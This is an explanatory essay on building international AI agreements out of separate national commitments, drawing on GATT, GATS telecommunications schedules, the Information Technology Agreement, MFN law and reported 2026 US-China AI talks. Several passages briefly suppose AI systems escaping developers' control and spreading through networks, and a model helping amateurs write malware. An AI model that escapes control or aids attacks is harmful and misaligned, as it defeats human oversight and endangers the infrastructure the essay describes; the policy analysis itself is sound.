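# International AI agreements built from separate national commitments, and how their benefits could reach states that do not sign

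## What the agreements would contain and where AI diplomacy stands

International agreements on artificial intelligence are promises between governments about how they, or the companies on their territory, build and use AI. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. A laboratory's newest flagship model counts as frontier AI this year but probably won't in three years, when newer models have overtaken it. Few countries have companies that can build such models, but the effects reach nearly everyone. Any agreement is therefore likely to involve a few states that can promise a great deal and many others that have little to promise but much at stake.

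The simplest agreement would impose one rule on all signatories. Alternatively, each government could negotiate its own commitments, which would be combined in one treaty, with some of the benefits extended to states that do not sign. Trade negotiators have used this approach for decades. Other proposals would have governments set their own targets, keep the benefits for members, or share them with the whole world. Some governments would prefer not to make binding commitments.

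### The basic terms

In a hypothetical example, State A is home to leading AI laboratories and State B makes the equipment that chip factories need. State C has neither industry, but its hospitals and banks depend on AI, as those in A and B do.

If states A and B conclude a treaty and state C stays out, A and B are parties, meaning states that have accepted the agreement's obligations, and C is a non-party. The treaty may set out what each party owes in a schedule of commitments, an annexed list of what that state has promised. The parties' schedules can differ and still be equally binding. For example, A's might require safety tests before its laboratories release a new model, while B's might guarantee deliveries of chip-making equipment.

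In a most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause, one state promises another any advantage it gives to any other state. The effect is equal treatment, though the name suggests special treatment. If state A has made this promise to state C, perhaps in an older treaty, and then offers state B's hospitals cheap use of a medical AI model, A must offer C's hospitals the same terms.

A spillover is an effect on non-parties, good or bad, that occurs without any clause providing for it. For example, if testing in A shows that a model would help amateurs write malware, and the laboratory fixes it before release, people in C are safer too, although C signed nothing. Free-riding means enjoying an agreement's benefits while staying out and avoiding its burdens. C would free-ride if it built up its own laboratories, let them skip the tests, and still benefited from A's testing.

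### Two questions that often get mixed up

The commitments in an agreement can be common, with every party owing the same thing, or national, with obligations that differ between parties. Whether the benefits extend beyond the parties is a separate design question. A group of states could adopt identical rules and share the benefits with the world, or negotiate very different promises and share the benefits with no one outside the group.

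| | Benefits stop at the parties | Benefits also go to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| **Common commitments** | A club: every member meets one standard and gets things that outsiders can't | One rule for the states that build frontier AI, with access for every state |
| **National commitments** | Separate schedules, with advantages for parties only | Separate schedules plus an MFN clause; self-chosen pledges |

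Two of the views do not fit the table well. Self-chosen pledges are clearly national, but they usually create no special advantages to grant or withhold, so they are in the right-hand column mostly by default. Refusal to be bound has no cell because a government that takes this view rejects the commitments before considering their form. Real arrangements can also be hard to place. According to VOA (2026), the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a framework for protecting AI supply chains, in November 2026. It is closest to the top-left cell.

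### Restraint and access

The table is silent on what the states are promising, and this turns out to matter more than either axis.

A promise of restraint is a promise to hold back, or to go ahead only after some precaution. For example, a government might cap the computing power a laboratory may use to train one model, or require tests before a model is released. A promise of access is a promise to provide something, such as the use of a model, a shipment of chips, or a warning that an AI system has got out of its developers' control.

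Restraint and access commitments affect non-parties differently. If A keeps a dangerous model off the market, the added safety necessarily reaches C as well as B. An MFN clause adds nothing here, because A has given B no separate advantage that C could claim. With access, A can choose to ship chips to B but not C, give a login only to B's officials, or telephone only B's government. A therefore has a real choice between the table's two columns only for access, since the left-hand column is mostly unavailable for restraint.

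States that do not sign can free-ride on restraint, since the state that holds back bears the burden and everyone shares the gain, but not on chip shipments, which can be withheld from them. The concern applies mainly to states that could build frontier models themselves, since a state with no laboratories avoids very little by staying out. If the parties want to reward joining, they have to use access, because it is the benefit they can withhold.

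Kinds of access differ in scarcity and risk. Chips are scarce, so sending one to C leaves fewer for others, and C may use it to train a model that the parties had agreed not to train. In that case, generous access undoes the restraint. A warning is easy to give, and A will often want C to have it, because an autonomous agent that spreads through computer networks will not stop at the borders of the treaty area. Use of a finished model falls between these two cases. A few promises involve both restraint and access. For example, testing a model before release is restraint, but it also produces a report that A can share or keep to itself.

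### The United States and China

The talks that matter most for frontier AI are between Washington and Beijing. By December 2026 they had produced a promise of the kind of access that is easiest to grant, warnings about incidents, and one spoken promise of restraint in using AI in war.

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials would hold AI talks, the first such dialogue under Trump's administration, before Xi's visit to the United States in September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng then negotiated for twelve hours in Manhattan just before the visit. Bessent came away with a name for the talks, the "USA-China AI Dialogues", a plan to meet again in Shenzhen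 two months later, and the idea of an "incident line" for constant communication. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* describes the next step as shared protocols for critical threats. The threats Bessent had in mind were autonomous agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors.

The summit confirmed the outline. On 26 September both governments announced a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese Foreign Ministry published a single page that CBS News found light on details. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue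 amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the US government calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. On the day of the announcement, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. Taken at face value, those remarks exclude limits on American development and most kinds of access for China, which leaves roughly the incident mechanism and the dialogue.

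In mid-November VOA, drawing on Reuters, reported that the emergency mechanism was not yet operational and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The mechanism is meant only to stop an AI incident, or a misunderstanding about one, from growing into a national security crisis. Bessent said the Shenzhen talks would work out how each side should warn the other about safety problems and how the two could share methods for testing advanced systems. Sharing test methods would go further than a hotline, since both governments could then check their own laboratories' models in comparable ways, but it would only give them access to the methods and would not commit either to test anything.

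But on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. The Chinese summary also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials also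 held the AI dialogue session that both governments had scheduled for November.

The most specific result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding restrains how armed forces use AI, which is a grave matter, but it places no limit on how anyone trains or releases a frontier model. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, and in the same interview he defended the chip restrictions.

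It is also hard to know how reliable the promise is. No written statement released after the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's published line about human control is compatible with it, but is more general and doesn't mention the military. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. Bessent's version depends heavily on the word "major", which no agreed text defines. Such an understanding also depends heavily on the two men who reached it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised. The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits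 Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The United Nations

The United Nations hosts non-binding talks on AI that are open to every state. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to review the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. The resolution scheduled sessions of the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It limited both the dialogue and the panel to non-military AI, so the understanding that Bessent described falls outside their scope.

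The dialogue lets governments compare policies but does not give them a treaty to ratify. It matters here mainly because it includes states with no AI laboratories or chip industry. These states do not take part in the US-China talks, and their treatment as non-parties is at issue.

### The Council of Europe convention

The furthest governments have gone in a written agreement on AI is a framework convention that covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Negotiators worked on it for about two years and opened it for signature in September 2024. Unlike earlier non-binding instruments, it legally binds states that ratify it, as the think tank GPPi notes, though the text reflects compromise as well as ambition.

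A state that signs a treaty expresses support for it, but accepts its obligations only when it later ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. In a leaflet, the Council of Europe counts all G7 members as signatories, presumably because the EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy, which are not listed individually.

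According to a Council of Europe release, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The only ratification in the October count was from the EU, which is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states. Even if four member states had ratified the day after that count, the convention would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027, so it was not yet in force in December 2026.

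The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this condition "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is legally binding in form but works, for now, mainly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing, and the broad wording means they don't have to change domestic law immediately. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep"), published by the Hungarian business site Portfolio in 2026, sets out his analysis and adds two reasons for the delay. One is the ordinary slowness of ministries and parliaments. The other is that entry into force would create a Conference of the Parties, which some governments may be in no hurry to have. This standing meeting could interpret the convention, monitor how states carry it out and gradually build shared expectations. Signatures still have some legal effect in the meantime, because the Vienna Convention on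 the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose.

The convention mostly sets common commitments, but it lets each party choose how to cover private companies. Its obligations apply to AI use by public authorities. For private companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's main chapters or address the risks through other appropriate measures. The Dutch Treaty Database reproduces three of these declarations. Norway will apply the main chapters, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without specifying them.

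These declarations fall far short of a schedule of commitments. Each state chooses between two options and writes its own declaration, and other states neither bargain over it nor give anything in return. But private companies build most frontier AI, so the convention lets its parties differ on the activity that an agreement on frontier AI would have to cover.

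## Separate national bargains bound into one treaty

Governments negotiate their national schedules in a trade treaty with each other, unlike their declarations under the Council of Europe convention. One government agrees to cut a tariff that hurts another country's exporters in return for a similar cut that helps its own, and the treaty records both commitments.

The argument for negotiating over AI in this way is that states differ greatly in what they can offer. A common rule requiring every party to test frontier models before release would bind the few states with laboratories. A state whose companies make chip-production equipment would have nothing to do under that rule, although it knows where the machines go and could tell the others. In a bargain, each government can contribute what it has. A burdensome promise is also easier to defend at home when the legislature can see what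 the country received in exchange. Each government would only have to prefer the whole package to having none, without first agreeing with the others on a philosophy of AI regulation.

Trade also offers a precedent for reaching an agreement quickly. In 1947 governments were drafting the Havana Charter, which would have created an International Trade Organization with rules on employment, investment and services as well as trade in goods. According to the blog post *More GATT Negotiating History* (2017), some negotiators feared that the charter would take too long and delay the tariff cuts, so they devised a simpler agreement that could go ahead without it. That agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), took effect on 1 January 1948, and the planned organisation was never created. GATT's members were still applying the agreement "provisionally" almost four decades later,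 according to the preface to GATT's *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986).

### How governments negotiated the GATT

Fifteen countries began talks in December 1945 on cutting tariffs and binding them, which means promising not to raise them above a stated level. The group had grown to 23 by the signing on 30 October 1947.

*Multilateral Trade Bargaining* (Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu, 2015) describes the ground rules these governments adopted for their meeting in Geneva. Concessions had to be reciprocal, so no country had to make one without an adequate return. A government could not raise a tariff just before the talks merely to bargain it down again. It also could not widen its preferences, the special low tariffs that some countries, mainly in the British Commonwealth, gave one another. For most countries, the GATT text measures those preferences as of 10 April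 1947.

Before the talks opened, each country sent the others lists of the tariff cuts it wanted, product by product. According to UK Parliament's *Tariffs and preferences*, Sir Stafford Cripps, the British trade minister, told the House of Commons in March 1947 that Britain had sent provisional lists to every country in the preparatory group except Chile, Lebanon and Norway, which had joined the tariff talks later. When the talks opened, each country offered the concessions it would make if it got what it had asked for.

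Under the principal-supplier rule, a country had to consider concessions only on products that the other negotiating countries mainly supplied, or were likely to. Suppose Norway bought most of its tractors from the United States and a few from Canada. A lower Norwegian tariff would apply to every member, so both would benefit, but the United States would gain the most and could offer the most in return. In 1947 the rule counted the negotiating countries together, so a product could qualify even if no single one of them was its main supplier. If most of the tractors came from a country outside the talks, Norway could refuse to discuss them, because the country that gained most from a lower tariff would offer nothing in return.

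Delegations then bargained in pairs, all at the same time. Twenty-three countries can form 253 pairs, but EBSCO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade Is Signed* counts 123 negotiations. About half the pairs therefore did not negotiate, presumably because they had too little to trade.

Simultaneous bargaining made possible deals that no two countries could have reached alone. Suppose Brazil wants a concession from France, France wants one from India, and India wants one from Brazil. No two of them can make a swap, but all three can get what they want if they settle together. Bagwell and colleagues call this multilateral reciprocity. In their model, a deal is reciprocal when a country's exports grow by as much as its imports. Under multilateral reciprocity, this balance has to hold across all of a country's deals, but not necessarily in each one.

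Binding the bargains into one treaty also helps when one concession benefits several countries. Suppose the United States cuts its wool tariff in a deal with Australia, and South African exporters gain too. American negotiators can then ask South Africa for a tariff cut without offering anything more in return. Each deal is lopsided, but the two together may balance. As each pair of countries finished negotiating, others could read the results and adjust their own agreements.

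Finally, each country drew up a single national schedule listing the best treatment it had offered anyone on each product, and extended that treatment to all the other participants. Together, the schedules combined the results of 123 bilateral negotiations and contained some 45,000 tariff concessions, affecting about $10 billion of trade, or a fifth of the world total.

Article II of the GATT gives these lists their legal force. Its first paragraph obliges each party to treat the others' trade no less favourably than its schedule provides, so a scheduled tariff is a maximum. Paragraph 7 makes the schedules "an integral part of Part I of this Agreement", so a government that charges more than its schedule allows breaks the treaty itself, and the common articles on consultation and lost benefits apply.

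Other common articles of the GATT restrict the indirect ways a government could undo a concession. Without them, a government that had promised a 10% tariff could still keep imports out by valuing the goods at twice their price, giving a monopoly the sole right to import them, or taxing them heavily once they were inside the country.

The bargains depended closely on each other, as records from a later round show. Bagwell and colleagues studied the American negotiations at Torquay in 1950–51, where talks between the United States and Britain broke down midway. Other countries then withdrew some of their offers to the United States, evidently because they had been counting on benefits from an American-British deal. American negotiators, meanwhile, moved goods they had been discussing with Britain into new offers to other countries. An AI treaty built from paired bargains would have the same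 weakness. If the United States and China failed to reach a deal, smaller states might withdraw promises they had made in the expectation of one.

### Services schedules and the 1997 telecommunications commitments

Tariffs are easy to list in a schedule because each entry needs little more than a product and a rate. Most AI commitments would concern regulation, so the schedules governments use for trade in services are the closer precedent.

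The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) came out of the round of talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Some of its obligations bind every member, such as the duty to publish relevant regulations. Each member also has a national schedule, where it lists the services it agrees to open to foreign suppliers. For each service, the member states any remaining limits on each of four ways of supplying it: selling across the border, serving customers who travel to the supplier, setting up a business in the customer's country, and sending staff there. The schedule also has a column for additional commitments, which can cover regulation.

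Governments left most of basic telecommunications, such as telephone calls and data transmission, for later negotiation. A ministerial decision published by the WTO set a deadline of 30 April 1996 and required any commitments to go into the schedules annexed to GATS. It also barred participants from changing their telecommunications policy in the meantime to gain leverage, much as the GATT rules had barred last-minute tariff increases.

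The talks failed at the deadline. American companies thought other countries had offered too little, and the United States walked out. A second attempt succeeded on 15 February 1997 (Drake and Noam, 1997, *The WTO deal on basic telecommunications*). It produced 55 schedules covering 69 governments, with one schedule for the European Union. Those governments accounted for over 90% of the world market.

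Phillip Spector, a lawyer, pointed out that this "agreement" was really a compilation of schedules. A protocol, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 28 November 1997* (1997), attaches these schedules to GATS, so negotiators did not have to write a new treaty with its own general articles.

The schedules differed widely. El Salvador offered full competition at once, while Jamaica's timetable ran to 2013. New Zealand kept a 49.9% limit on any single foreign firm's stake in Telecom New Zealand. Of the 61 governments that promised some competition in voice telephony, 25 phased it in. The WTO counted a service as committed if a schedule allowed at least two suppliers, so its totals cover a wide range of commitments.

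Opening a market on paper does little good if the national telephone company can refuse to connect a newcomer's calls. Negotiators therefore drafted a common text on regulation, the Reference Paper. It set out six principles:

- safeguards against anti-competitive conduct by dominant suppliers
- fair terms for connecting to their networks
- neutral administration of universal-service obligations, which are duties to serve everyone
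- public licensing criteria
- regulators separate from the companies they regulate
- fair allocation of scarce resources such as radio frequencies and telephone numbers

Governments negotiated the paper together, but each decided how much of it to adopt as an additional commitment in its own schedule. A government that disliked one principle could modify it there without reopening the text for everyone else. According to *The WTO Negotiations on Basic Telecommunications*, 31 of the 48 governments that had made offers by April 1996 included the paper (65%). By February 1997, 57 of 69 had committed to it in whole or with a few modifications (83%).

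Drake and Noam disagreed about how much the deal achieved. Drake argued that governments had at first offered only what they already did, but that many, including South Korea and El Salvador, went beyond their existing plans in the last year of talks. Noam answered that the deal was useful but overrated, because most of the policy changes were already under way, and warned that it could even slow liberalisation in some cases. His objection would probably apply to the first AI schedules too, since governments can most easily promise what their laboratories already do.

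In GATT practice, a binding promise not to raise a low tariff counts in principle as a concession equal to cutting a high one, according to the WTO's guide to the article on tariff negotiations. By the same reasoning, a state that already requires safety tests could get credit for promising to keep requiring them.

### An invented example with three states

This example is hypothetical, and its letters refer to different states than in the earlier example. State A hosts the leading AI developers, State B hosts their main rivals, and State C makes chip-production equipment.

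A and B negotiate first. B wants to hear quickly if one of A's developers loses control of an AI system, and A offers a warning within 72 hours. In return, A wants B to have independent testers check, before each new model is released, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and B agrees.

A then asks C who is buying chip-production machines, because a large unexplained purchase may be the earliest sign of a secret chip factory. C offers quarterly records but insists that A warn it within 24 hours if an AI system escapes, because C's electricity grid depends on software that such a system could attack. A agrees.

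C also asks B to test its models for hacking ability. B agrees in exchange for yearly totals of C's exports. B accepts what looks like a poor bargain because it knows that consolidation will also bring it the quarterly records that C promised A and the faster warnings that A promised C.

| State | What it promised in pairs | What its schedule contains |
|---|---|---|
| A | Warnings to B within 72 hours and to C within 24 hours | Warn every party within 24 hours if a developer loses control of an AI system |
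| B | Biological-weapon tests for A and hacking tests for C | Allow no release of a frontier model until independent testers have checked it for both dangers |
| C | Quarterly records to A and yearly totals to B | Send every party quarterly records of exported chip-production machines, with buyers and destinations |

A single treaty contains the three schedules and a set of articles that apply to every party. One article defines what counts as losing control, who qualifies as an independent tester and when a model has been released. Without these definitions, B could call a launch to ten million users a "preview" and skip the tests, much as a customs office could undo a tariff cut by changing how it values goods. Under the review article, the parties meet every year to update the schedules, and a state that wants to drop a promise must offer something of similar value in its place. Disputes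 go first to consultation and then to an independent panel.

Combining the bargains into one treaty matters more for some of these promises than for others. It gives B faster warnings and fuller export records than B negotiated for itself. A and C would benefit from the restraint in B's schedule even without a combined treaty, but B could withhold the test report from them, so a careful negotiator from C would ask for the report as well as the test.

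B might also object that A, which hosts the leading developers, has no duty to test anything. B's companies would have to wait for test results while their competitors released models freely. A common text on testing, modelled on the telecommunications Reference Paper, could address this. A and B would both attach it to their schedules, perhaps with small differences, and C, which has no developers, could leave it out. Separate commitments work best where states have different things to offer. States that compete in the same activity will probably each demand that the other accept much the same rule.

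Another state, D, has hospitals and banks that depend on AI but no laboratories or chip industry. None of the other states wants anything from D enough to offer a commitment in return, so D doesn't take part in any of the paired bargains. It would receive A's warnings only if an MFN clause extended them to D or A chose to share them.

### AI proposals that draw on trade treaties

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites both GATT and GATS, but it is weak support for this design. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work for the conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. They survey models for AI governance from nuclear safety, climate, public health, transport and trade. They cite the WTO for the value of impartial, enforceable dispute settlement,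 but the survey does not discuss requests, offers or national schedules. They also caution that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions, and they favour a framework centred on the United Nations.

Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, come closer. They think a global AI treaty is improbable because the United States, the European Union and China regulate so differently, and they propose building AI rules through bilateral trade agreements. Governments would put technical definitions in an annex that a joint committee could amend, and set deadlines for turning promises to "endeavour" into binding ones. They would give notice before imposing export controls on chips, except in urgent national security cases, and notify each other of AI safety incidents that could cross borders. The incident notices closely resemble State A's promise in the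 example, and an amendable annex could keep a schedule current between full negotiations.

However, the proposal does not combine its agreements into one treaty. Kushe and Mugdha would proceed one agreement at a time and hope that a multilateral framework slowly grows out of the results. Before 1947, the United States negotiated tariffs in much the same way, through a sequence of bilateral deals under its Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act. In the GATT rounds, countries instead bargained simultaneously, which made three-way exchanges possible, and put the results in one treaty. A series of separate AI agreements would have neither feature, and it could leave companies with several definitions of the same incident.

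Existing trade agreements offer little to build on. Kushe and Mugdha count only 18 that make any provision for AI, mostly in aspirational language. They also cite a WTO estimate that 2% of regional trade and digital economy agreements contain an explicit AI provision. The China–Mauritius agreement, signed in 2019, was among the earliest to mention AI, but only in passing. The Australia–Singapore Digital Economy Agreement of 2020 was the first with an article devoted to AI, but in that article the two countries promise only their best efforts.

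In *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, Khorana and Mahate (2026) scored 16 agreements involving 50 countries on rules they consider relevant to AI, in five areas: data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government data, the location of computing facilities, and domestic data infrastructure. These rules affect how companies train and sell AI systems, but none of the five areas concerns testing models or reporting incidents.

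Each rule earns up to five points for its place in the structure of the agreement, five for its location and five for its legal force, so an agreement can score at most 75. The average is 30. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact among Pacific countries, works out at 40, largely because of its binding rules on data flows and computing facilities. The index gives weak promises too much credit, since the China–Mauritius agreement works out at 8 and half of those points come from placing a loosely worded rule in the main text.

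Khorana and Mahate find that agreements converge on which subjects they cover before they converge on how binding their commitments are. They also show how a government can use a footnote to undo a commitment. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement, bars each member from requiring companies to keep computing facilities on its territory. It allows exceptions for legitimate public policy, but a footnote lets each government decide for itself when an exception is necessary. A similar footnote in an AI schedule could leave State B formally bound to test models but free to decide which models need testing.

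### Where AI commitments fit worse than tariffs

Tariff negotiators can compare concessions by multiplying each rate cut by the value of the trade it affects. The figures are rough, but a finance ministry can check them. No formula can compare the value of a commitment to give warning within 24 hours with that of a commitment to provide a quarterly export record. Governments would therefore have to rely on judgment to decide whether an AI bargain was fair, and opponents at home could easily claim that it wasn't.

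The telecommunications deal suggests that governments can trade commitments without a shared unit. In that deal, 69 governments traded ownership limits, licensing rules and interconnection duties, which do not add up to a single number either. But all the governments were opening markets, and companies could estimate the value of a licence in Brazil or Korea. Those companies also lobbied for the deal. Drake describes firms with international ambitions pressing for openness at home in return for access abroad. An AI laboratory that has to delay a release for tests gets no new market in exchange, unless its government has bargained for one.

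Another difficulty is that an AI negotiation might involve only a dozen promises that matter. Tariff negotiators had tens of thousands of tariff lines, so a delegation that was one concession short could usually add another product. At Torquay, negotiators adjusted the list of products far more than the size of each cut. In an AI negotiation, if State C withdrew its offer of export records, State A might find nothing else C could offer that was worth a 24-hour warning.

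Tariffs are also visible at the border. An exporter who pays too much duty has a customs bill to prove it and a reason to complain to its government. If a laboratory loses control of a system for six hours and says nothing, other governments may never find out, so compliance is harder to check. Of the three schedules in the example, C's is probably the easiest to check, because its machines are large, few companies make them, and they cross a border.

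AI commitments can also become outdated faster than tariff commitments. A 10% tariff on wheat will mean much the same in twenty years, but a duty to test models above a fixed amount of computing power may soon cover ordinary models while missing dangerous ones. The telecommunications negotiators faced a milder form of this problem. They defined basic services broadly, as moving a customer's information without changing its form or content, so that the definition would include new technologies. AI negotiators could likewise define an incident by what happened, regardless of the kind of model involved. Disputes would still take a long time to settle. On the timetable that Drake described in 1997, a WTO panel could take six months, the decision on its report another 60 days and an appeal 90 more. A model that State B had released without tests could be in use for most of a year before the case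 ended.

Enforcement is perhaps the part of the WTO model that fits AI worst. Under WTO rules, a state that wins a dispute can eventually get permission to retaliate, usually by withdrawing its own concessions. This works with tariffs because a higher duty hurts the offender's exporters and brings in revenue, even if consumers pay for some of it. The same method would work for a few AI promises, such as promises to supply chips. But if C stopped sending export records and A responded by withholding its warnings, an escaped AI system could spread unnoticed through C's networks and from there reach A's.

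## How most-favoured-nation clauses reach states that did not sign

Under an MFN clause, a government owes equal treatment only to the states to which it has promised it. Suppose state D took no part in the bargains between A, B and C. If A has promised equal treatment only to B and C, D has no legal complaint when A warns them about an escaped AI system and doesn't warn D.

States sometimes gain from a narrow agreement they never joined, when an older, wider treaty already links them to the parties and contains a most-favoured-nation (MFN) promise. The WTO treaties are the most important example. A WTO member that stays out of a tariff deal among other members can often claim the lower tariffs anyway, because the participants promised it equal treatment when they joined the WTO.

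### The promise has to come first

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts rules for the United Nations, worked on MFN clauses from 1967 to 1978. Article 7 of its *Draft Articles on Most-Favoured-Nation Clauses* (1978) provides that a state is entitled to MFN treatment only if another state has taken on an obligation to give it. The commission's *Draft Articles on most-favoured-nation clauses with commentaries* (1978) explains that governments are free to favour some states over others. The commission found no evidence that the habit of putting MFN clauses in commercial treaties had become customary law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding. A state left out might call the favouritism unfriendly, but that alone gives it no right to the same terms.

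The International Court of Justice had faced a related question in 1952, in the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company case. Britain had an MFN promise from Iran and wanted to rely on treaties that Iran had made with other countries. The majority held that the treaty containing the MFN clause was the "basic treaty", and that Iran's treaties with others had no legal effect between Iran and Britain on their own.

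Suppose an old treaty obliges A to give D's companies MFN treatment in AI services, and A then gives B's companies better terms. Under the draft articles, A can't refuse D those terms on the ground that B gave something in return for them, or that A and B agreed to limit them to B's companies. D doesn't need to show that A and B have a treaty, because favourable treatment in practice is enough.

But D's claim covers only the subject of the clause, so a clause about AI services would not entitle D to chips. The claim lasts only as long as A keeps treating B that way. If A treats every foreign company badly, the clause is what the commission's commentary calls "an empty shell", because D is entitled only to the same bad treatment.

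Governments can also make a most-favoured-nation clause conditional, so that the beneficiary gets the better treatment only if it provides agreed compensation or treats the granting state equally well. Under an unconditional clause, the beneficiary gets that treatment without having to give anything in return.

These articles are a guide to the law and do not bind anyone as a treaty. The International Law Commission recommended a convention, but its *Most-favoured-nation clause (Part One)* (2015) lists none. The commission also said that its draft mixed existing law with new proposals without separating the two, so a government that dislikes an article can argue that the article was never law.

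### The Information Technology Agreement

The best example of an umbrella in practice involves the hardware that AI runs on. In December 1996, 14 governments, counting the European Communities as one, agreed in Singapore to abolish import duties on information technology products under what is known as the Information Technology Agreement (ITA). The products listed in the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) include computers, integrated circuits and equipment for making chips.

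Each participant wrote the tariff cuts into its own GATT schedule. Each sent a draft to the others by 1 March 1997, and the participants reviewed the drafts and approved them by consensus. Duties then fell in equal steps, normally reaching zero by the start of 2000.

Using the schedules gave other WTO members a more secure benefit than a separate treaty among the 14 would have. The GATT's MFN clause, in Article I, obliges a member that favours one country's products to extend the advantage to all members "immediately and unconditionally". Other members would therefore have benefited from a separate treaty too, but only while the 14 kept it in force. A tariff in a GATT schedule is a promise made directly to every member. As the commission notes in its commentary, a member can claim it in its own right, whatever happens to the original deal. The government that made the promise can still withdraw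 it, but has to withdraw it from everyone.

Since outsiders would benefit from the tariff cuts without making any themselves, the participants wanted most of the large traders to join before the cuts began. They set a critical mass for going ahead, which required governments representing approximately 90% of world trade in the products to have accepted by 1 April 1997. The original 14 participants accounted for well over 80%. The text allowed some discretion if the total fell slightly short, but the participants didn't need it. According to the WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997), they approved 25 schedules covering more than 92% of that trade.

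The WTO (2012) estimated that world exports of IT products had almost tripled since 1996, to $1.4 trillion in 2010, or 9.5% of all goods trade. The estimate doesn't show how much of this growth the ITA caused, because demand for computers and phones would have risen anyway. By late 2020, the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* page listed 82 participants, which accounted for about 97% of trade in IT products.

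By 2015 the list left out newer products, and some of the participants agreed that year to extend it. According to the WTO's *The Expansion of Trade in Information Technology Products (ITA Expansion)* (2015), the extension added 201 products, which had annual trade of about $1.3 trillion and included newer kinds of chip, GPS equipment and MRI scanners. Some of these products faced high duties, such as 35% on video cameras in certain markets. The 24 participants represented 53 WTO members, because the EU negotiates as one, and accounted for about 90% of trade in the products. They expected 95.4% of their imports of these products to be duty-free by 2019.

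All 162 members of the WTO at the time gained duty-free access to those 53 markets. India, for instance, is not a participant, but an Indian maker of GPS equipment can sell to Japan without paying duty. India has no obligation under the expansion to remove its own duty on Japanese equipment.

The ITA makes chips cheaper to import but doesn't oblige anyone to sell them. This is a serious gap for AI because the trade barriers governments argue about most are export controls. The GATT's MFN clause also covers rules and formalities for exports, so in principle a member that makes licences easier to get for one buyer should do the same for the rest. But Article XXI allows exceptions for essential security interests, and a government that restricts advanced chips will almost certainly rely on it.

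### Rules on how governments license services

Some WTO members have also used their services schedules to extend benefits to outsiders. New rules on the domestic regulation of services took effect for a first group of members in February 2024. According to the WTO (2024), 71 governments, which account for 92.5% of world services trade, have committed to the rules.

The rules deal with procedure. A government that adopts them must publish what an applicant needs to get a licence, give an indicative time for a decision, and explain a refusal. It can still decide how strict the licence should be. Developing countries can delay individual provisions by up to seven years in sectors where they have difficulty. The least-developed countries need not apply the rules until they leave that category.

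Each participating government can enter the rules in the additional commitments column of its own GATS schedule, as telecommunications negotiators did in the 1990s with their common text on regulation. Only governments that do so have to follow the rules, but service suppliers from every WTO member benefit.

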